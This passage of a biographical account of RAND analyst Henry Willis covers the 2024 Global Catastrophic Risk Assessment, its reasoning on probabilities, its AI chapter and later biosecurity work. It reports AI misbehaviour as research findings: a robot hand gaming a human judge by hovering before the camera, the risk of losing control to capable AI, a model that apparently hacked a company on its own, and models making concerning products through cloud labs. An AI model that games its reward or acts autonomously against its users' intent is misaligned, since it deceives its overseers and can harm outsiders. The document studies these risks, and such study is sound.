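After Willis compared hazards to the United States for DHS, his next large project covered events that could damage civilization worldwide, including some that have never happened.

### A request from Congress

In 2022 Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act. The act defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", and existential risk as the potential for human extinction. It requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA to coordinate an assessment of both risks for the next 30 years. They must then add a strategy for catastrophes to federal emergency plans and test it in a national exercise.

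DHS and FEMA requested the assessment from HSOAC, the research center RAND runs for DHS. Willis led the project with Anu Narayanan, who had worked with him on a 2016 study of infrastructure and natural hazards. RAND announced the resulting report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), on October 31 in a newsletter, *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (RAND, 2024).

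RAND does not explain in its account of the project why Willis led it, but his experience comparing unlike hazards for DHS was probably one reason. His earlier research shaped the method. Willis and his colleagues cite the Carnegie Mellon ranking papers, Lundberg's dissertation and the 2018 assessment for DHS when they list the features of a risk that affect how people perceive it. They sort ways of reducing risk with a scheme by M. Granger Morgan, one of Willis's coauthors at Carnegie Mellon. One of the two peer reviewers was Baruch Fischhoff, another coauthor from those years, who knew this kind of analysis very well but was not an outsider to it.

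### Six threats and four kinds of harm

The act called for an assessment of asteroid and comet impacts, nuclear war, severe climate change, severe pandemics, supervolcanoes and threats from the "use and development of emerging technologies". Among emerging technologies, the team focused on artificial intelligence and synthetic biology (the engineering of organisms), and covered synthetic biology under pandemics. The team reviewed unclassified research on each of the resulting six threats and asked what causes the risk, what harm it could do, how good the evidence is, whether the risk will change over the next decade and what could reduce it.

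The team considered four kinds of harm. Mortality is the number of deaths, to the nearest power of ten. Ecosystem instability is damage to the natural systems people depend on, and societal instability is the disruption of economies and governments. Reduced human capability, an idea they took from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, is the loss of things such as health, relationships and control over one's surroundings.

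The last three categories let the team count a disaster that kills relatively few people but brings government and society to a halt. They also discussed a definition with a threshold of 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage. Read literally, it would include heart disease, which kills more than 20 million people a year, and leave out a slow collapse of institutions. But the broader approach is harder to apply consistently, because the team chose not to define or measure reduced human capability precisely, and a reader cannot tell how much of it would amount to a catastrophe.

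Willis and colleagues concluded that global catastrophic risk had been rising and would probably keep rising over the next decade. Their main judgments on each threat follow.

| Threat | Likelihood | Evidence | Change over the next decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervolcanoes | A supereruption about every 15,000 years | Clear that they happen; weaker on when, where and global effects | Constant |
| Asteroids and comets | An object 3 km across about every 10 million years | Geologic record and astronomical observation | Constant or decreasing |
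| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century run from negligible to above 80 percent | Good on direct effects, weaker on indirect ones | Increasing |
| Climate change | Less than a 1 percent chance of warming above 4°C | Good on near-term temperatures, weaker on later decades and tipping points | Increasing |
| Pandemics | Human behavior raises it; no overall figure | Strong for natural outbreaks, little for laboratory accidents or engineered pathogens | Increasing |
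| AI | Deeply uncertain | Little data and little rigorous modeling | Increasing |

The last column of a table in the assessment lists the risk from AI as increasing, but according to the text beside it, the uncertainty is too large to determine with any confidence how the risk is changing.

### Whether priorities need probabilities

In 2005 Willis had urged Congress to measure terrorism risk by expected annual consequences. The 2022 act also called for likelihoods, but only where estimates were feasible and credible. Willis and his colleagues gave the figures they had but did not rank the six threats by expected losses. They explained why under the heading "Why We Do Not Focus on Probabilities".

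The team thought the evidence was too thin because AI is new, supereruptions are rare and happened long ago, and scientists do not fully understand what could cause extreme climate change. Analysts often fill such gaps with structured elicitation, a fixed procedure for getting probabilities from experts, but the team expected this to fall short for very new or poorly understood risks.

They also argued that the six threats arise from such different processes that comparing them mainly by probability "would submerge more information than it would reveal". They preferred to describe, step by step, how each catastrophe could unfold. They illustrated how this helps planners with the example of a severe solar storm that knocks out the power grid. Engineers could harden equipment or install controls that shut the grid down on warning, utilities could stockpile transformers, and governments could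 store food. A planner can list these measures without knowing how likely the storm is, although how much it makes sense to spend on them depends on that likelihood.

An expected-loss figure would also hide a moral disagreement. The team cited an estimate that, under certain assumptions, 80 trillion more people could live in the future. An event with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone now alive has an expected loss of about 8,000 lives. Including the 80 trillion who would never be born raises that to about 80 million. Some utilitarians would count them, while people who put present suffering or obligations to their own community first might not. Willis and colleagues wanted an approach that people on both sides could accept.

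The argument for quantifying catastrophic risks is that officials still have to divide the budget. An official who spends more on asteroids than on pandemics is acting on some view of the odds, and if analysts don't supply one, the official's own may never be written down or checked. *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes* argues that governments should set catastrophe policy by standard cost-benefit analysis, and that this alone would justify doing more. The proposal also reduces the difficulty about future generations, because governments would fund projects aimed mainly at the distant future only if people alive today were willing to pay for them.

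The assessment's figures allow comparisons that the team did not make. At the rates in the table, a supereruption is about 670 times as likely in any given year as the impact of a 3 km asteroid. Estimates of the probability of nuclear war range so widely, from zero to 80 percent, that an average would mean little, but a threshold is still useful. Nuclear war is more likely than a supereruption this century if its probability is above roughly 0.7 percent, the chance of a supereruption in 100 years. A planner can judge whether it is above that threshold without choosing a single estimate. LaTourrette and Willis had used the same kind of break-even reasoning on the border rule.

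The team was right not to rank all six threats by expected loss, because the estimates for AI and engineered pandemics would have been guesses. But ranges and thresholds would have helped the officials who must act on the assessment. Without them, officials can end up setting priorities by the quality of the evidence. One of the five recommendations is to develop plans for a risk once there is adequate evidence to assess it, which favors well-studied dangers such as asteroids over more likely but less understood ones. Willis and colleagues partly guarded against this by also calling for more research and for planning methods suited to uncertainty that research cannot remove.

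Those methods come from work on deep uncertainty, a term that Robert Lempert, who contributed to the assessment's general chapters, helped define. The assessment uses it for situations in which people do not know, or disagree about, the probabilities, how a system works, or how to value the outcomes. It advises testing a set of measures against many possible futures, looking for those in which the set fails, and adjusting it as new information arrives. Willis had hedged in a similar way across three outlooks on terrorism in 2005, but each of those outlooks came with numbers, which most of the 2024 scenarios lack.

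In the assessment, Willis and colleagues used two related terms less carefully. Analysts normally use "aleatory" for chance variation and "epistemic" for gaps in knowledge, which research can reduce. Willis and colleagues described epistemic uncertainty as involving things that are "not knowable" and then wrote that research can sometimes make them known. The usual definitions would be more useful to a planner deciding what research to fund.

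Public opinion about these threats is easier to measure than their probability. RAND's list of Willis's publications includes a 2025 survey, *U.S. Adults' Perceptions of Six Possible Global Threats and Hazards*, which appears to cover the same six. Officials can use such a survey to learn what people worry about and where they might support action, but not as a substitute for evidence about the threats. The ten-hazard survey had already shown that quick rankings can match the facts only loosely, even for hazards far more familiar than supervolcanoes.

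### The chapter on AI

Nidhi Kalra and Emily Lathrop wrote the assessment's chapter on AI, so the chapter's conclusions are not Willis's personal forecast. They treated AI mainly as something that makes other dangers worse, "like pouring gas on a fire", because AI has no physical force of its own.

They described two ways this could happen. People who want to cause a catastrophe could use AI to help them, or AI in an important system could pursue something other than what its users intended. As an example of the second, they cited a 2017 experiment in which Paul Christiano and colleagues trained a robot hand to grab a ball while a human judged its success. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, which looked like a successful grab and earned the same reward.

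A similar failure in a military warning system could convince a leader that a nuclear attack was under way. In finance, Kalra and Lathrop pointed to Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in a day in 2012 because of a fault in its new software. They also discussed attacks on power grids, fake images and videos that weaken trust in elections, and the possibility that people lose control to more capable AI systems.

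Kalra and Lathrop considered the likelihood of an AI catastrophe deeply uncertain, but they reported surveys of AI researchers. In 2016 and 2022, the median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that advanced AI would have an extremely bad long-run effect on humanity, such as extinction. A similar survey in 2019 found 2 percent. Kalra and Lathrop treated these figures as a record of researchers' opinions and a reason for more research.

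The chapter is less cautious about loss of control. Kalra and Lathrop wrote that there was "no compelling evidence" it could happen in the next 30 years. They cited two sources, an article on AI consciousness and a paper on whether the abilities of language models really emerge suddenly, but neither is about loss of control. A lack of evidence also does not make an event unlikely, as Willis and colleagues warned in an earlier chapter when they distinguished low confidence from low probability.

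The assessment is also weak on recovery. It lists measures for responding to and recovering from the other five threats but marks this step as "not applicable" for AI because the pathways are too uncertain. Yet several of those pathways end in emergencies that FEMA and health agencies already prepare for, such as a power cut or an epidemic.

Willis appears to have published little about AI under his own name, and none of the titles on RAND's list of his publications mentions it. The closest he comes to stating his views is in the assessment's general material, which he wrote with six colleagues. They expected AI both to worsen other threats and to help manage them, for instance through better vaccines and asteroid detection, and described the pace and limits of the change in risk as deeply uncertain. According to RAND's summary of a March 2024 panel, one of the six, Benjamin Boudreaux, said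 AI "might be a slow-moving catastrophe" and worried less about a sudden disaster than about harms that build up over time.

### Evidence since 2024

Kalra and Lathrop described scenarios of catastrophe from uncontrolled AI as "thought exercises". There is now much more evidence about what AI can do. In a July 2026 interview published as RAND's *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era*, Sella Nevo, the director of CAST, said that a leading AI model had just hacked an outside company on its own to achieve its goals. One break-in is much less serious than a global catastrophe, but it is an actual case of a system pursuing a goal in a way people did not want.

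The evidence on biology is more mixed. Kalra and Lathrop had argued that information alone does not produce a weapon, because someone still has to do the laboratory work. A randomized trial by Hong and colleagues, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), supports this argument. In the trial, 153 novices attempted a core set of biology tasks in a real laboratory, and help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed them.

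Nevo said that in CAST's evaluations with METR, a group that tests AI models, newer models had designed and made some potentially concerning products with no human involved. The models used cloud laboratories, which carry out experiments ordered over the internet. Nevo added that models were getting closer to being able to make pathogens on their own, though the interview includes no figures. The trial tested whether AI makes an inexperienced person better at laboratory work, so its result is weak evidence about someone who doesn't need to do that work. If automated laboratories will fill such orders, the practical barrier that Kalra and Lathrop relied on becomes weaker, and screening by the laboratories becomes more important.

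In *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure Artificial Intelligence Development*, Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues (2025) judged that researchers had done a lot to evaluate AI's biological risks but had not sufficiently developed practical steps to reduce them. They proposed seven strategies to develop first.

### Willis's work on biosecurity

Willis had worked on biological emergencies long before he joined CAST. Between 2008 and 2010 he published several studies of how communities could hand out medicines quickly in an emergency. One evaluated the Cities Readiness Initiative, a federal program that prepares large cities to get antibiotics to their whole population within 48 hours of an anthrax attack. Another, *Developing National Standards for Public Health Emergency Preparedness with a Limited Evidence Base* (2010), addressed officials' need for standards before there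 are enough disasters to learn from, a problem Willis would meet again in 2024.

He then turned to biosurveillance, the search for early signs of an outbreak. He published a paper on improving its analysis in 2014 and returned to the subject in 2024 with *Navigating Uncertainty in Public Health Decision-Making*, which he wrote with Jalal Awan and Laura Faherty, according to RAND's biography. The article concerns value of information, a way to work out how much a piece of evidence is worth to someone making a decision.

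Suppose a city thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a new disease is spreading. Acting now would stop it and cost $20 million. Doing nothing would cost $150 million if the disease is spreading, or $15 million on average, so without more information the city should wait. A test that showed for certain whether the disease was spreading would let the city spend the $20 million only in the one case in ten that required it, for an average of $2 million. The test is therefore worth up to $13 million. A test that could not change the city's decision would be worth nothing.

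This calculation needs a probability, but a rough one is often enough. The test would be worth at least $6.5 million if the chance of an outbreak were anywhere from 5 to 30 percent, so the city should buy it at $5 million even without a more precise estimate. Anthony Barrett has used the same approach to value research on global catastrophes, according to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Risk & Decision Analysis*. The approach may suit such risks better than a ranking because it shows which missing facts are worth paying for.

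Willis's more recent publications on RAND's list deal with three practical problems. RAND's research is usually done in teams, so the titles indicate his subjects more than his personal opinions.

The first problem is how much new technology helps people who want to cause harm. A 2025 paper demonstrates a "transparent, repeatable" method for assessing how their capabilities change as technology matures and spreads. The lack of evidence on engineered pathogens was one of the main gaps in the 2024 assessment. Repeating the method would at least help others see whether a change in the answer comes from the technology or from the choice of experts.

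The second is detection. Ordinary tests look for a known germ and can miss a new one, while pathogen-agnostic methods look for signs of any infectious agent. Another 2025 paper compares the cost of several such methods with how well they detect new pathogens. A 2026 framework covers how to evaluate wastewater surveillance, which can pick up an infection in a community before many people have seen a doctor. Willis is a former wastewater engineer.

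The third is what biosecurity researchers should publish. A study that exposes a weakness helps both the people who could fix it and those who might exploit it. A 2026 publication offers guidelines and a toolkit for deciding what to disclose. In 2013, Willis advised DHS to share analysis as a rule. That advice is harder to apply in biology, where nobody can take back a dangerous finding once it is public.

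Willis now does this work at CAST, which RAND says is part of its Global and Emerging Risks division. He had previously been deputy director in the homeland security division. In July 2026 his biography gave his title as associate director for biosecurity research, but by November RAND's *Staff* page for the center listed him as Head of Biorisk and Resilience. It is unclear whether his duties also changed.

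The same page lists Steph Guerra as Head of AIxBio, the center's name for its combined work on AI and biology. Guerra, but not Willis, coauthored *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* (Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop about the misuse of AI in the life sciences. Willis's title suggests a broader responsibility for biological risks, whether or not they involve AI, and his recent papers on detection, wastewater and the cost of preparing for pandemics fit that description.
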